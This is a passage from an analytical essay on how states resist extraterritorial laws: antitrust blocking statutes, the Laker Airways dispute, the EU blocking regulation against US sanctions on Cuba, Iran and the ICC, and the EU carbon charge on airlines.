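The American sales ban was lifted on 3 March 2022, after Altair, an American software company, bought World Programming and paid the North Carolina judgment in full, according to Altair (2022). Its announcement mentions no repayment by SAS. In the model above, clawback had reduced F, the damages, but the American court responded by raising X, the cost of losing the market, and Altair paid because it wanted that market.

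### Australia and Canada

Australia's Foreign Antitrust Judgments (Restriction of Enforcement) Act 1979 let the attorney-general declare a foreign antitrust judgment unenforceable in Australia, or reduce it. In June 1979 the attorney-general made an order aimed at the Chicago uranium suit. The order protected the four Australian defendants from enforcement at home, but they settled in March 1981. One mining company, CRA, contributed $6.8 million, and another, Pancontinental, agreed to pay US$3 million. According to Maher, CRA might have wanted to settle because it had significant business in the United States and some of its executives were reportedly afraid to travel there. Its chairman also readily acknowledged that a settlement would let it into the world's largest uranium market. The attorney-general revoked the order in June 1981.

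In 1984 Australia replaced its earlier laws with the Foreign Proceedings (Excess of Jurisdiction) Act, which covers evidence and judgments and adds a right of clawback. Canada passed its Foreign Extraterritorial Measures Act the same year. It lets the attorney-general forbid companies to produce records or obey a foreign measure. The attorney-general can also refuse or reduce a foreign antitrust judgment, and the company can then sue to recover what it has paid. Unlike the British clawback, the Australian and Canadian ones depend on a decision by the attorney-general. Neither appears to have led to an award.

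### Laker Airways

Freddie Laker's airline sold cheap transatlantic flights and collapsed in February 1982. Its liquidator sued in Washington, alleging that rival airlines had conspired to drive it out of business. He claimed $350 million before tripling, and the defendants included British Airways and British Caledonian.

The two British airlines obtained a temporary order from the High Court in London stopping Laker from suing them in America. The judge in Washington, Harold Greene, then forbade the other airlines to seek similar orders. In May 1983 the London judge decided that the American suit should go ahead. The next month the British government used section 1 of the 1980 act to forbid British airlines to comply with American antitrust measures. The Court of Appeal then granted an injunction against Laker's American suit, reasoning that because of this ban the airlines could no longer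 produce the documents they needed for their defence.

In March 1984 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld Greene's order. Wilkey (1984), writing for the court, blamed the conflict on Britain's attempt to shield its companies from American law. Judge Kenneth Starr dissented, preferring a narrower order out of respect for comity, according to the American Society of International Law's note on *Laker Airways Limited v. Sabena, Belgian World Airlines* (1984). The House of Lords ended the conflict in July by lifting the English injunction. Laker had no equivalent claim in English law, so stopping the American suit would have left it with no trial anywhere. The Lords also held that the British government's orders were lawful, so British airlines had to defend a billion-dollar claim while the government forbade them to hand over documents.

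The US Justice Department was meanwhile considering criminal charges. In March 1983 Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, asked President Reagan for talks, and a week later he refused to halt the investigation. In June the transport secretary, Tom King, urged using the 1980 act partly "to negotiate satisfactory future arrangements to prevent such disputes recurring", according to the index of British files in the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *PREM19/1298* (2014). Reagan closed the investigation in November 1984. A television documentary described in The Independent attributed this to persistent lobbying by the British government, which feared a prosecution would wreck its plan to sell British Airways to private investors.

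The same plan gave Britain a reason to end the civil suit. By August 1985 ministers were writing that a settlement would remove "one of the major legal problems" delaying the sale, according to the files listed in the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *PREM19/1665* (2014). The airlines settled that year, and Freddie Laker personally accepted $8 million from British Airways, according to the magazine Airways. Soon afterwards the foreign secretary, Geoffrey Howe, described Britain's position in aviation talks with Washington as "extremely weak". The 1980 act had not stopped the lawsuit. Reagan ended the prosecution, but a personal appeal from a close ally explains his decision at least as well as the act does.

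### Agreements between competition authorities

Between 1976 and 1991 the United States signed four agreements on how governments should handle such cases. Each side promised to notify the other of investigations that touched its interests and to consult when they clashed. The 1982 agreement with Australia went further on private lawsuits, which the US government cannot simply drop. Australia could ask the US government to tell the judge the outcome of any consultations. The 1991 agreement with the European Community added "positive comity", which lets one side ask the other to act against anticompetitive conduct on the other's territory. None of the agreements bound the courts or changed either side's law.

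| Partner | Blocking laws that reached antitrust cases | Agreement with the US |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | No general one | 1976 |
| Australia | 1976, 1979, 1984 | 1982 |
| Canada | Ontario 1947, federal 1976 and 1984 | 1984 |
| European Community | None of its own | 1991 |
| Britain | 1964, 1980 | None in this period |

When Maher wrote in 1982, Canada and the United States had had a consultation procedure for more than twenty years, apparently without much success.

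The law in the other countries changed more. Germany had applied its cartel law to foreign restraints with effects in Germany since the 1950s. In 1988 the European Court of Justice upheld the Commission's authority over foreign wood pulp producers who had fixed prices for European buyers. British ministers had once ordered shipping lines not to answer American questions, but the Enterprise Act 2002 made price-fixing a crime in Britain, punishable by up to five years in prison. In 2008 the House of Lords refused to extradite a British executive, Ian Norris, for price-fixing, but only because his alleged conduct predated the new offence. Britain extradited him in 2010 on a related charge of obstructing justice.

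The United States was late and uneven in limiting how its antitrust law applied abroad. Congress narrowed the Sherman Act's reach over foreign trade in 1982, but in *Hartford Fire* (1993) the Supreme Court let an antitrust case against London reinsurers go ahead over Britain's objections, because British law had permitted their conduct without requiring it. The Court changed direction in *Empagran* (2004), where companies that had bought vitamins outside the United States at cartel prices sought triple damages in Washington. It held that the Sherman Act does not cover a foreign buyer's loss that is independent of the cartel's effects in the United States.

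### Did blocking force the negotiation?

There is good evidence that blocking laws worried Washington. Rosenthal and Flowe (1980) warned in *A New Approach to U.S. Enforcement of Antitrust Laws Against Foreign Cartels* that a bill then before Congress to strengthen cartel enforcement would provoke further foreign retaliation, and that a president who signed it could destroy his credibility abroad. Rosenthal had supervised the US criminal investigation of the uranium cartel, so he had little reason to favor the blocking states. The Australian agreement followed directly from the uranium dispute, and its clause on private suits addressed the complaint that had led Australia to legislate.

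The table fits poorly with the stronger claim that blocking ended the conflict. Germany and the European Community got agreements without antitrust blocking laws of this kind, while Britain had the toughest statute and got none. Australia and Canada passed their clawback laws after signing agreements, which suggests that they did not expect consultation to be enough. The uranium producers and the airlines did not wait for diplomacy either, and paid to settle because they wanted to do business in America.

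The arguments in *Empagran* point to the other explanation. Germany, Canada, Japan and Britain were among the governments that asked the Court for restraint. They argued that American triple damages would deter cartel members from confessing under these governments' own amnesty programmes, an argument that only governments that punish cartels could make. They were no longer defending their companies' right to form cartels. Blocking laws probably hastened some of the consultation agreements, but the quarrel faded because the home states came to want most of the same cases to succeed. The two sides never agreed about tripling damages, and British courts still block American judgments on that point, as Motorola found in 2025.

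## Laws that forbid obeying foreign sanctions: the EU, Cuba and Iran

The EU answered American sanctions on Cuba and Iran with a regulation that makes it unlawful to obey them. Sanctions conflicts concern business that a company's home state wants it to continue, whereas the antitrust conflicts arose when American courts sought documents or money from companies over past conduct.

A state's primary sanctions bind its own citizens and companies and anyone on its territory. Secondary sanctions penalize foreign companies for dealing with a sanctioned country. If a European company deals with a blacklisted Iranian bank, the United States can exclude the company from public contracts, cut it off from American financial markets, fine it, or add it to the same blacklist (Schmidt 2026, *Hintergrund, aktuelle Rechtsprechung und aktuelle rechtspolitische Entwicklungen im Bereich der Sanktionsabwehr*).

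Schmidt accepts that some of these sanctions are lawful. A state may decide who enters its own market, so sanctions that only close that market have a territorial link to the state. Sanctions that go further lack this link, and most governments regard them as illegal. In June 2021, 184 countries voted for a UN resolution that expressed concern about the effects abroad of the American law on Cuba.

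### The Helms-Burton Act

After the 1959 revolution, Fidel Castro's government confiscated American-owned farms, refineries, hotels and docks in Cuba. A US commission later certified 5,913 claims worth about $1.9 billion before interest, and Cuba has not paid them. President Clinton resisted a bill to help the claimants until February 1996, when Cuban fighter jets shot down two small planes flown by an exile group. The next month he signed it into law as the Cuban Liberty and Democratic Solidarity Act, usually called Helms-Burton after its sponsors.

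Title III of the act lets Americans sue anyone who "traffics" in confiscated property, which includes using it or profiting from it. Under the U.S. Code's *Liability for trafficking in confiscated property claimed by United States nationals*, the defendant owes the value of the property, usually with interest since the confiscation. The court triples the damages if the commission had certified the claim, or if the defendant kept trafficking for more than 30 days after a written warning. The claim must exceed $50,000, not counting the tripling, and the president can suspend the right to sue.

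Title IV of the Helms-Burton Act requires the US government to refuse entry to the executives and controlling shareholders of any company that traffics in confiscated property claimed by US nationals, and to their spouses and minor children. In 1996 the government applied the rule to executives of Sherritt, a Canadian company that mined nickel in Cuba. *OFAC Cuba Enforcement of Titles III and IV of Helms Burton* explains that lawyers have called both titles secondary sanctions because they attach consequences to transactions outside US jurisdiction.

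Congress justified Title III as a remedy for theft. It found that the US government had an obligation to protect its citizens against wrongful confiscation, and that lawsuits would deny traffickers any profit from Castro's seizures. Europeans objected that a Spanish hotel company leasing land from the Cuban state had broken neither Cuban nor Spanish law. International law has long let a government protest when a foreign state takes its nationals' property, but many claimants were Cuban citizens when Cuba took theirs and became American only afterwards.

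### What the EU regulation requires

The Council of the European Union adopted *Council Regulation (EC) No 2271/96* on 22 November 1996. It covers companies incorporated in the EU, including subsidiaries of American companies, and most people who live there. It blocks only the foreign laws listed in its annex. The first list contained the American laws on Cuba and a 1996 act that penalised large investments in Iranian and Libyan oil.

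Anyone covered by the statute whose economic interests a listed law harms must inform the European Commission within 30 days. Article 4 bars courts in the EU from giving any effect to a foreign judgment or administrative decision based on a listed law, so an American who wins a Title III suit cannot collect the award in Madrid.

Article 5 forbids anyone covered from complying with a requirement or prohibition based on a listed law, "actively or by deliberate omission", even through a subsidiary. The ban also applies to requests from foreign courts. The only exception is that the Commission, after consulting a committee of the member states, can authorise a company to comply if refusing would seriously damage the company's interests or the EU's.

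Article 6 lets a company recover all its losses and legal costs from whoever caused them, and courts can seize that party's assets in the EU, including shares. This clawback is wider than the one in Britain's 1980 law, which returns only the part of an award that exceeds compensation. Sovereign immunity protects the US government, so the natural defendant is the American who sued under Title III.

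Article 9 leaves penalties to each member state and requires only that they be "effective, proportional and dissuasive". Germany set a maximum fine of €500,000. Schmidt, citing a 2020 German study, reports that Germany had never imposed one.

In the model above, the regulation raises b·B and lowers both f and F. The annex lists consequences that the regulation cannot prevent: loss of access to American banks and government contracts, bans on imports into the United States, and closed ports. These are all part of X, the cost of losing the market.

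### The first round: a truce over Cuba

The EU also complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO), which judges trade disputes between governments, and in October 1996 asked for a panel to hear the case. The Clinton administration replied that Helms-Burton was a matter of national security, so the WTO had no authority to rule on it. Both sides had reason to avoid a judgment. If the panel accepted the American argument, any government could excuse a trade barrier by calling it security policy. If it rejected the argument, Congress might turn against the WTO, which was less than two years old.

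The EU and the United States settled in two steps. In an understanding of April 1997, the EU suspended its complaint, and the United States said it expected to keep suspending Title III as long as Europe continued its efforts to promote democracy in Cuba. A second understanding, signed in London in May 1998, dealt with future investment. The EU agreed to deny government loans and insurance to companies that invested in illegally confiscated property, and Clinton agreed to ask Congress for power to waive Title IV. He also waived sanctions on the French oil company Total and its Russian and Malaysian partners, who were investing $2 billion in Iran's South Pars gas field.

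Congress never granted the power to waive Title IV. But every president suspended Title III, usually for six months at a time, until 2019, and the WTO panel's authority lapsed in 1998. This left little need for the EU regulation, and Schmidt notes that authorities hardly applied it.

The truce is the best evidence that blocking can get a regulating state to negotiate, but the order of events weakens that evidence. Clinton first suspended Title III in July 1996, four months before the EU adopted its regulation. By then the EU had begun its WTO complaint and was threatening to retaliate, so European anger probably influenced his decision. The regulation was one part of the European pressure, along with the WTO case, which neither side wanted to finish.

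### BAWAG and the Cuban accounts

The best-known attempt by a government to enforce the ban came in Austria. In 2007 the American investment fund Cerberus was buying BAWAG, one of the country's largest banks. American ownership would bring BAWAG under the primary embargo on Cuba, and the bank closed the accounts of about 100 Cuban customers. After a public outcry, the foreign ministry under Ursula Plassnik, who said Austria was not the 51st American state, opened proceedings against the bank in April.

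BAWAG reopened the accounts, and Austria dropped the case in June without a fine. The ban had worked for the customers, but the bank could reopen their accounts safely only because the US Treasury had granted a licence. That exception covered a hundred small accounts that mattered little to the embargo.

### The second round: Iran

In 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the EU to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. On 8 May 2018 President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal, arguing that it was too weak and too short to stop Iran getting a bomb. Washington then restored its secondary sanctions in two stages, on 7 August and 5 November. International inspectors had repeatedly found Iran in compliance, and the European governments wanted to preserve the deal. Iran had accepted it in return for trade, so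 they needed European companies to stay in Iran.

The Commission used its power to amend the annex, adding the restored American laws on Iran on 6 June 2018. The change took effect on 7 August, the day the first sanctions returned. France, Germany and Britain also asked the United States to exempt their companies, as it had exempted Total twenty years earlier, but it refused.

Total had returned to South Pars in 2017 with a 50.1% share of a project worth $4.8 billion. Eight days after Trump's announcement, it warned that it would leave unless it received a waiver. American banks took part in more than 90% of Total's financing, and Americans held more than 30% of its shares. It had more than $10 billion invested in the United States and had spent less than €40 million on the Iranian project.

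| Company | What it did in 2018 |
|---|---|
| Siemens (Germany) | ruled out new business in Iran in May |
| Maersk (Denmark) | announced in May that it would wind down its shipping business there |
| PSA, maker of Peugeot (France) | began suspending its Iranian joint ventures in June, after selling about 445,000 cars in Iran in 2017 |
| Daimler (Germany) | stopped its activities in Iran on 7 August, the day the extended ban took effect |
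| Total (France) | left the South Pars project in August |
| SWIFT (Belgium) | cut a number of Iranian banks off from its payment messages in November |

PSA is a surprising name on the list because it had not sold cars in the United States since 1991, but it was preparing to return there and, like any large company, needed banks that deal in dollars. The EU's own lender, the European Investment Bank, also held back. The Commission had made it eligible to finance projects in Iran, but the bank's president, Werner Hoyer, said that it could not play an active part there without endangering its business elsewhere.

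EU trade in goods with Iran fell from about €21 billion in 2017 to about €5 billion in 2019. Imports from Iran, mostly oil, fell from about €10 billion to less than €1 billion. Other causes, such as Iran's recession, explain some of the fall in exports, but the sanctions helped cause the recession.

European governments did not prosecute the companies that left. Proving an offence would have been hard, because the regulation forbids a company to leave Iran in order to obey American law but does not require anyone to do business there. In its 2018 guidance, the Commission stated that companies were free to start, continue or end business in Iran as they saw fit. A company that left because of American sanctions could therefore avoid liability by citing weak sales instead.

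In January 2019 France, Germany and Britain set up a company called INSTEX to try to avoid the need for banks. It was designed to match payments for imports and exports so that no money had to cross the Iranian border. It completed one transaction, for medical goods, in March 2020, and its owners dissolved it in 2023.

### Bank Melli against Telekom

The courts finally interpreted the ban in a dispute over phone and internet contracts. Bank Melli, which the Iranian state owns, bought these services for its Hamburg branch from Telekom Deutschland for about €2,000 a month and always paid on time. In November 2018, soon after the United States put the bank back on its blacklist, Telekom cancelled all the bank's contracts, along with those of at least four other companies in Germany with Iranian links. Telekom's parent group earned about half its revenue in the United States.

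German law makes a legal act void if it breaks a statutory prohibition, so Bank Melli argued that the cancellation had no effect. A lower court in Hamburg ruled that Telekom could not cancel immediately but could cancel with ordinary notice. On appeal, a higher Hamburg court referred questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which answered them in its *Judgment in Case C-124/20 Bank Melli Iran* (2021).

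The judges first held that the ban applies even when no American official has ordered the company to do anything. Sanctions work mainly through the threat of penalties, so a ban that applied only after a direct order would miss most of their effect.

A company may cancel a contract with a blacklisted customer without giving reasons. Under ordinary German rules, the customer would have had to prove the company's motive, but it can seldom see the company's internal papers. The court ruled instead that if the evidence suggests at first sight that the company was obeying American law, the company must prove that it had another reason.

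The court's third answer limited the ban's force. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects the freedom to run a business, so the German judges could not void the cancellation if this would cause Telekom disproportionate loss. They had to weigh the aims of the regulation against the probability and size of Telekom's losses if it kept its customer. They also had to consider that Telekom had apparently never asked the Commission for permission to comply with the sanctions.

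This test gives the weakest protection where the American threat is strongest. Companies with the most to lose in the United States have the best excuse for obeying American sanctions, provided they apply for an authorisation, while companies with no interests there have no excuse but had little reason to obey anyway.

The German fine could not have changed Telekom's decision either. T-Mobile US, the group's American business, made a profit of about $2.9 billion in 2018, and the parent's share was about $1.8 billion. Even if Telekom had been certain to pay the maximum fine of €500,000, a roughly one-in-3,000 chance of losing its share of one year's profit would have had a higher expected cost.

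In October 2022 the Hamburg court decided for the bank. The bank's branch manager told Iranian media that Telekom would have to restore the service, according to the Financial Tribune's *Hamburg Court Rules in Favor of Bank Melli*. Schmidt criticises the judges for considering only what Telekom believed, and not whether keeping the customer would really have broken American law. In Schmidt's view, this punishes an attitude and makes the ban wider than the sanctions it is supposed to counter.

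Companies have since had more success with the authorisation procedure. Clearstream, a German company that holds securities for banks, had paid the US Treasury $152 million in 2014 to settle claims over Iranian assets. When sanctions returned, it froze an affected customer's account and applied to the Commission for permission to comply. Under the Commission's guidance, the ban still applies while it considers such a request. A Frankfurt court held in 2023 that enforcing the ban during that time would be disproportionate, unless the case for enforcement clearly outweighed the company's likely losses. In practice, the ruling lets a company obey American sanctions from the day it files its application. Schmidt defends the ruling, which was also appealed, as a consistent use of the test from *Bank Melli*.

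### Title III comes to life

Trump let the suspension of Title III lapse on 2 May 2019, and the lawsuits began that day. The EU and Canada called the decision a breach of American commitments. The EU now faced the situation for which it had written the regulation.

In 2020 a claimant in Miami sued Iberostar, a Spanish hotel company, over a hotel in Cuba. Iberostar told the judge that Article 5 covered even the requests of foreign courts, and that it could be fined up to €600,000 in Spain if it defended itself without the Commission's permission. The judge paused the case to let the Commission decide, giving the EU law more weight than most American courts had given the French documents statute. In 2022 a federal appeals court ended the pause, because the Commission had no deadline and could have kept the claimant waiting indefinitely.

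Most claimants have failed for other reasons. Americans can sue over property that Cuba took before March 1996 only if they acquired the claim before that month, which excludes people who inherited one later. Horizonte Cubano's *Four Years Since the Triggering of Title III of Helms Burton* calls this rule an "insurmountable obstacle" for most potential claimants. Foreign defendants can also argue that American courts have no authority over them.

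The US Supreme Court strengthened the claimants' position twice in 2026. The first case concerned Havana Docks, an American company that held a concession to run piers in the port of Havana until Cuba confiscated them in 1960. Four cruise lines used the piers from 2016 to 2019, after the Obama administration relaxed the rules on travel to Cuba. A federal judge in Miami ordered them to pay $439 million in total, the Miami Herald reported. The commission had certified the claim at $9.2 million, and interest and tripling raised that to about $110 million for each cruise line.

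An appeals court reversed the award because the concession would have expired in 2004 anyway. On 21 May the Supreme Court ruled eight to one for Havana Docks, according to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Rules Against Cruise Lines in Cuba Dispute* (2026). Justice Clarence Thomas held that the lines had used confiscated property by docking at the piers, regardless of what would have happened to the concession. Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed but worried that the company might now sue the million or so passengers too, according to Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Permits Claims Against Cruise Lines for Using Cuban Docks*.

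The second case, decided on 23 June, concerned property that Cuba had taken from a predecessor of ExxonMobil. Exxon sued CIMEX, a Cuban state company, which claimed sovereign immunity. The court held by six votes to three that Helms-Burton removes the immunity of Cuban state agencies, as Wolfe reported for Reuters. Exxon still has to win the case and then find Cuban assets to seize, and *Supreme Court Says Helms-Burton Abrogates Foreign Sovereign Immunity*, on Transnational Litigation Blog, identifies further obstacles to both in the decision.

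The cruise lines could not rely on the EU regulation for home-state protection, because three have their headquarters around Miami and the fourth, MSC, is based in Geneva. The two rulings increase F, the damages a European hotel company may face. Articles 4 and 6 still protect what the company owns in Europe, but they do not protect a hotel in Florida, and the company's executives and their families may lose the right to visit it.

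### The case for the regulation

Defenders of the regulation point to its role in EU foreign policy. Al-Haq's *Defending Justice* (2025), a brief by a Palestinian human rights group, admits that member states have done little to implement the regulation and differ in their approaches, but calls it an important achievement of unified EU action against sanctions that the EU considers illegal. Schmidt describes the regulation as a foreign policy instrument meant to protect both the EU's freedom to decide its own policy and its companies' trade.

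The main diplomatic purpose of the EU's 2018 update to its blocking statute was to persuade Iran that Europe was keeping its side of the nuclear deal. Iran stayed within the deal's main limits until the middle of 2019, more than a year after the United States withdrew. European governments had very little else to offer, so the update may have kept Iran within the limits for longer. But Iran complained throughout that it was getting no trade, and cited this when it began to exceed the limits.

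The other defence of the regulation is that it protects small firms. A company with no American customers has little to fear directly from Washington, but a supplier or bank that does fear Washington may drop it. The regulation gives the company a legal claim against that supplier or bank. In June 2019 a court in The Hague ordered Exact, a Dutch software company that an American investment firm was buying, to keep supplying a distributor in Curaçao that had customers in Cuba. Bank Melli, though not a small firm, won its phone lines on the same principle, and the shift in the burden of proof will help any customer that is cut off in this way.

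This protection works for existing contracts, but it cannot make a bank accept a new customer or process a payment from Tehran. The €5 billion of trade left in 2019 is not good evidence that it worked, because the American sanctions exempted food and medicine, and companies could continue that business without EU help.

The conflict over Iran sanctions ended much as the antitrust conflicts had. The home states came to want most of what the United States, the regulating state, had demanded in 2018. In 2025 Britain, France and Germany concluded that Iran was breaking the nuclear deal, and in September they brought back the UN sanctions that the deal had lifted. The EU also restored its own sanctions, including a freeze on the assets of major Iranian banks.

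### Sanctions on the International Criminal Court

The next test concerns the International Criminal Court (ICC), which sits on EU territory in The Hague and tries people for war crimes and similar offences. The United States is not one of its 125 member states. In February 2025 Trump authorised sanctions on anyone who helped the court investigate Americans or citizens of allied countries such as Israel. The United States argues that the court has no authority over nationals of countries that never joined it. The court and its members answer that it can try crimes committed on a member state's territory, whoever commits them.

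That month the Atlantic Council's *Could the EU 'blocking statute' protect the ICC from US sanctions?* (2025) warned that Dutch banks might stop serving the court for fear of penalties. In June the United States sanctioned four judges. Two had issued an arrest warrant for the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and two had worked on a case about American troops in Afghanistan, according to Gulf Today's *EU urged to activate laws to block US sanctions against ICC judges* (2025). One of the judges, Beti Hohler, was Slovenian. Slovenia and Belgium asked the Commission to add the sanctions to the annex, but the Commission chose to monitor the situation instead.

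Spain repeated the request in May 2026, when the United States had already sanctioned eleven of the court's judges and prosecutors, according to La Moncloa's *Request to the European Union to activate Blocking Statute* (2026). On 9 October the United States sanctioned the court itself. The secretary of state, Marco Rubio, promised to "dismantle the ICC, piece by piece, until Americans are threatened no longer", as quoted in *The US hits the ICC with sweeping sanctions* (2026). A licence gives companies six months to wind down their dealings with the court.

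Within days, the chairs of five European Parliament bodies called for the EU to use the regulation. So did the Coalition for the ICC's *Open Letter to the European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen* (2026), which warned that European banks, insurers and technology companies serving the court now risked secondary sanctions. But on 9 November the EU's foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, described the regulation as a last resort, and the Commission would not give a date for using it, according to EconoTimes' *EU Seeks to Keep ICC Operating* (2026).

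If the Commission acts, a Dutch bank will be in Telekom's position. It will break EU law if it closes the court's account to comply with US sanctions, and risk its access to dollars if it keeps the account open. The bank could ask the Commission for an authorisation to comply, but the ban would mean little if the Commission granted many of these. The regulation would cover the European subsidiaries of the court's suppliers in the United States, but not the suppliers themselves. Its wording also fits this case poorly, because it protects people engaged in trade and capital movements between the EU and other countries, and a court's account at a Dutch bank is not obviously either.

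The Commission could have fixed some of these faults. In 2021 it consulted businesses on reforming the regulation and planned to propose a reform the following year. In January 2026 Schmidt was still discussing ideas for reform, including faster decisions on authorisations, more uniform enforcement and better compensation for companies. In 2023 the EU adopted a separate law, the Anti-Coercion Instrument, which lets it respond to economic pressure with tariffs and other restrictions. These measures can affect the regulating state's exporters, so the EU can put pressure on Washington without placing the burden on European banks.

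Reboul (2026), in *The Clock Is Ticking*, urges the Commission to act before the American licence expires in April 2027. An addition to the annex takes effect only after the European Parliament and the member states have had two months to object, unless both agree sooner not to object. Without that agreement, the Commission would have to adopt the change by early February for it to take effect in time.

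## A US law against Europe's carbon charge on airlines

Six years before European companies left Iran under American pressure, the EU backed down in a conflict with the United States over one of its own regulations. It had begun to charge airlines for the carbon dioxide they emit on flights to and from Europe. The charge was meant to prevent harm to the public, like a safety rule and unlike antitrust damages or sanctions.

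### How the charge worked

The EU's Emissions Trading System (ETS) requires power stations and factories to hand in one permit, called an allowance, for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. Companies can trade allowances, and the EU issues fewer each year. A 2008 directive added airlines to the scheme from 1 January 2012. According to Jones Day's *EU aviation directive triggers thunderstorm in otherwise open skies*, the scheme covered all flights to or from EU airports, including those of foreign airlines. It counted emissions from the whole flight, including any part over the Atlantic or the United States. An airline owed €100 for each tonne it failed to cover, and an EU country could ask the European Commission to ban an airline that kept refusing to comply.

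The EU included foreign airlines for two reasons. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol had left emissions from international flights to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, which had still not agreed on any binding measure. A charge on European airlines alone would also have favoured their competitors on the same routes.

The cost of a flight came from a simple formula:

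Cost = (tonnes of fuel × 3.15 − free allowances) × price of an allowance

Burning one tonne of jet fuel produces 3.15 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Suppose an American jet carries 250 passengers from New York to London and burns 50 tonnes of fuel, emitting 157.5 tonnes of carbon dioxide. At about €8 an allowance, roughly the price in early 2012, the full charge would be €1,260, or €5 a passenger. But the EU gave airlines most of their allowances free. If free allowances covered 80% of the flight's emissions, the airline would pay €252, or €1 a passenger.

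### The airlines lose in court

The main American airline association and three airlines, American, Continental and United, sued the British government in London in December 2009. The High Court referred the case to the EU Court of Justice in May 2010, according to the National Law Review's *EU ETS to cap aviation greenhouse gas emissions*. The airlines argued that the EU was regulating flights outside its territory and that the charge amounted to a tax on fuel, which aviation agreements forbid. The British government answered that airlines wanting to land in the EU have to obey EU rules, according to the paraphrase in UK Human Rights Blog's *EU Court upholds greenhouse gas scheme against US airlines challenge* (2012).

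On 21 December 2011 the court upheld the directive (case C-366/10). It held that the Chicago Convention, the main aviation treaty, did not bind the EU because the EU itself had never joined it. On sovereignty, the court reasoned that the directive applied only to aircraft that used an EU airport, where the EU has full authority over them, and not to those that merely flew over Europe or the high seas. The EU could therefore attach environmental conditions to the use of its airports, even if part of the pollution occurred elsewhere. The court also rejected the comparison with a fuel tax, because the cost depended on the market price of allowances and on how many an airline received free, and an airline with some to spare could even make a profit.

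The ruling settled the matter for courts in the EU, but governments outside the EU had no duty to accept the court's view of international law.

### China's ban and the American act

In February 2012 China's aviation regulator barred Chinese airlines from joining the scheme or raising fares to pay for it without government approval. Later that month more than twenty governments, including those of China, India, Russia and the United States, met in Moscow and discussed retaliation, including similar bans, charges on European airlines and a review of the agreements that let those airlines fly to their countries. In March the parent company of Airbus reported that China was holding up orders for Airbus jets worth billions of dollars.

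Airlines had to report their 2011 emissions that spring. Eight Chinese and two Indian airlines did not, but nearly all the others did, including the American ones, which complied under protest.

The Senate passed the bill in September 2012, the House followed on 13 November, and President Obama signed it on 27 November. Tom Petri, who chaired the House aviation subcommittee, objected to "taxing airlines for the non-European portion of flights" and called ICAO the correct forum for an agreement, according to *Law Prohibits Unfair EU Taxation of U.S. Aviation*.

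U.S. Congress' *European Union Emissions Trading Scheme Prohibition Act of 2011* (2012) leaves any ban to the Transportation Secretary, who "shall prohibit" American operators from taking part in the ETS only if the Secretary finds that a ban is in the public interest. The Secretary must consider the effects on consumers and airlines, on economic, energy and environmental security, and on foreign relations, and must hold a public hearing at least 30 days before imposing a ban. If the EU amends its directive or governments reach an international agreement, the Secretary must reconsider any decision to impose a ban.

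The act also instructs officials to hold American operators "harmless" from the EU scheme, because a ban would have left them facing its penalties. An airline that handed in no allowances for the New York flight above would have owed €15,750 in penalties, compared with €252 to comply. But the act forbids using public funds to pay the penalties, so officials would have had to find another way to protect the airlines.

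No Transportation Secretary appears to have used the power. Congress has never amended the act, so the power is still available.

### The pause

The EU had backed down before the act became law. On 9 November 2012 ICAO announced high-level talks aimed at a global agreement by October 2013. The Commission paused the charge on flights to and from the rest of the world on 12 November, and the House voted the next day, according to the Environmental Defense Fund's *U.S. House passes superfluous bill to stop airlines* (2012). Flights within Europe stayed in the scheme. Airlines did not have to hand in their first allowances until April 2013, so none ever had to hand in allowances for a long-haul flight.

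The Commission meant the pause, known as "stop the clock", to last a year. In October 2013 ICAO agreed only to design a global scheme by 2016. The Commission then proposed charging long-haul flights only for the part of each trip in European airspace, but EU governments and the European Parliament kept them exempt. They extended the exemption in 2014, 2017 and 2023, and it expires on 31 December 2026.

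### The global scheme

In October 2016 ICAO's members adopted the Carbon Offsetting and Reduction Scheme for International Aviation (CORSIA). Airlines do not have to cut their emissions under it. They buy credits from projects that claim to reduce emissions elsewhere, and only for emissions above 85% of the 2019 level. Until 2032 the number of credits depends on the growth of the whole industry:

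Credits owed = E × (S − 0.85 × S₂₀₁₉) / S

E is the airline's emissions in a year on the routes the scheme covers, S is all airlines' emissions on those routes that year, and S₂₀₁₉ is their total in 2019. If total emissions are the same as in 2019, each airline owes credits for 15% of its emissions. The New York flight would then need about 24 credits, compared with 157.5 allowances under a full ETS charge. The EU stopped giving airlines their ordinary free allocation in 2026.

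| | ETS as first applied in 2012 | CORSIA |
|---|---|---|
| Flights | All to and from EU airports | International flights between participating countries |
| Emissions to pay for | All, less free allowances | Only a share, above 85% of the 2019 level |
| What airlines hand in | Allowances, mostly from a limited supply | Credits from projects in other sectors |
| Who enforces it | EU countries | The airline's home state |

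The last row matters most for cross-border enforcement. The EU could penalise a foreign airline because its aircraft landed in Europe, but CORSIA relies on each government to discipline its own airlines. In the *Joint letter aviation ETS scope extension* (2026), campaign groups and companies that want a wider ETS complain that the United States, China, India, Brazil and Russia have not put CORSIA into national law.

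The credits may also represent smaller emissions cuts than they appear to. *Flying blind*, by the campaign group Transport & Environment, reports that most of those available come from accounting adjustments that UN reviewers did not accept as real reductions. In April 2026 the commodities news service Argus reported that only one batch of 500,000 credits, from a project to stop methane leaks in Uzbekistan, would fully meet the Commission's planned quality rules.

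CORSIA does have the advantage that it can cover flights the EU could never charge, such as one from Singapore to Sydney. But it covers only about 60% of international aviation emissions, according to an industry estimate reported by Euronews (2026). The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) notes that ICAO itself expects emissions to keep growing above the scheme's baseline because not every country takes part.

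### The 2026 review

When EU lawmakers extended the exemption in 2023, they told the Commission to check by July 2026 whether CORSIA was in line with the Paris climate agreement and whether its members accounted for more than 70% of international aviation emissions. If CORSIA fell short, the Commission would have to propose widening the ETS.

On 17 July 2026 the Commission concluded that CORSIA had failed. It proposed to charge flights from Europe to airports within 5,000 kilometres of the largest airport at the EU's geographical centre, which GreenAir News takes to be Frankfurt. The charge would start in 2029, airlines could deduct what they had spent on CORSIA, and the Commission would review the scheme again in 2032. The charge would cover flights to Istanbul and Dubai but not to the United States, China, India or Brazil. The plan would leave 47% of European aviation emissions without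 a carbon price, according to T&E's *EU takes half-hearted step towards taxing international flights*.

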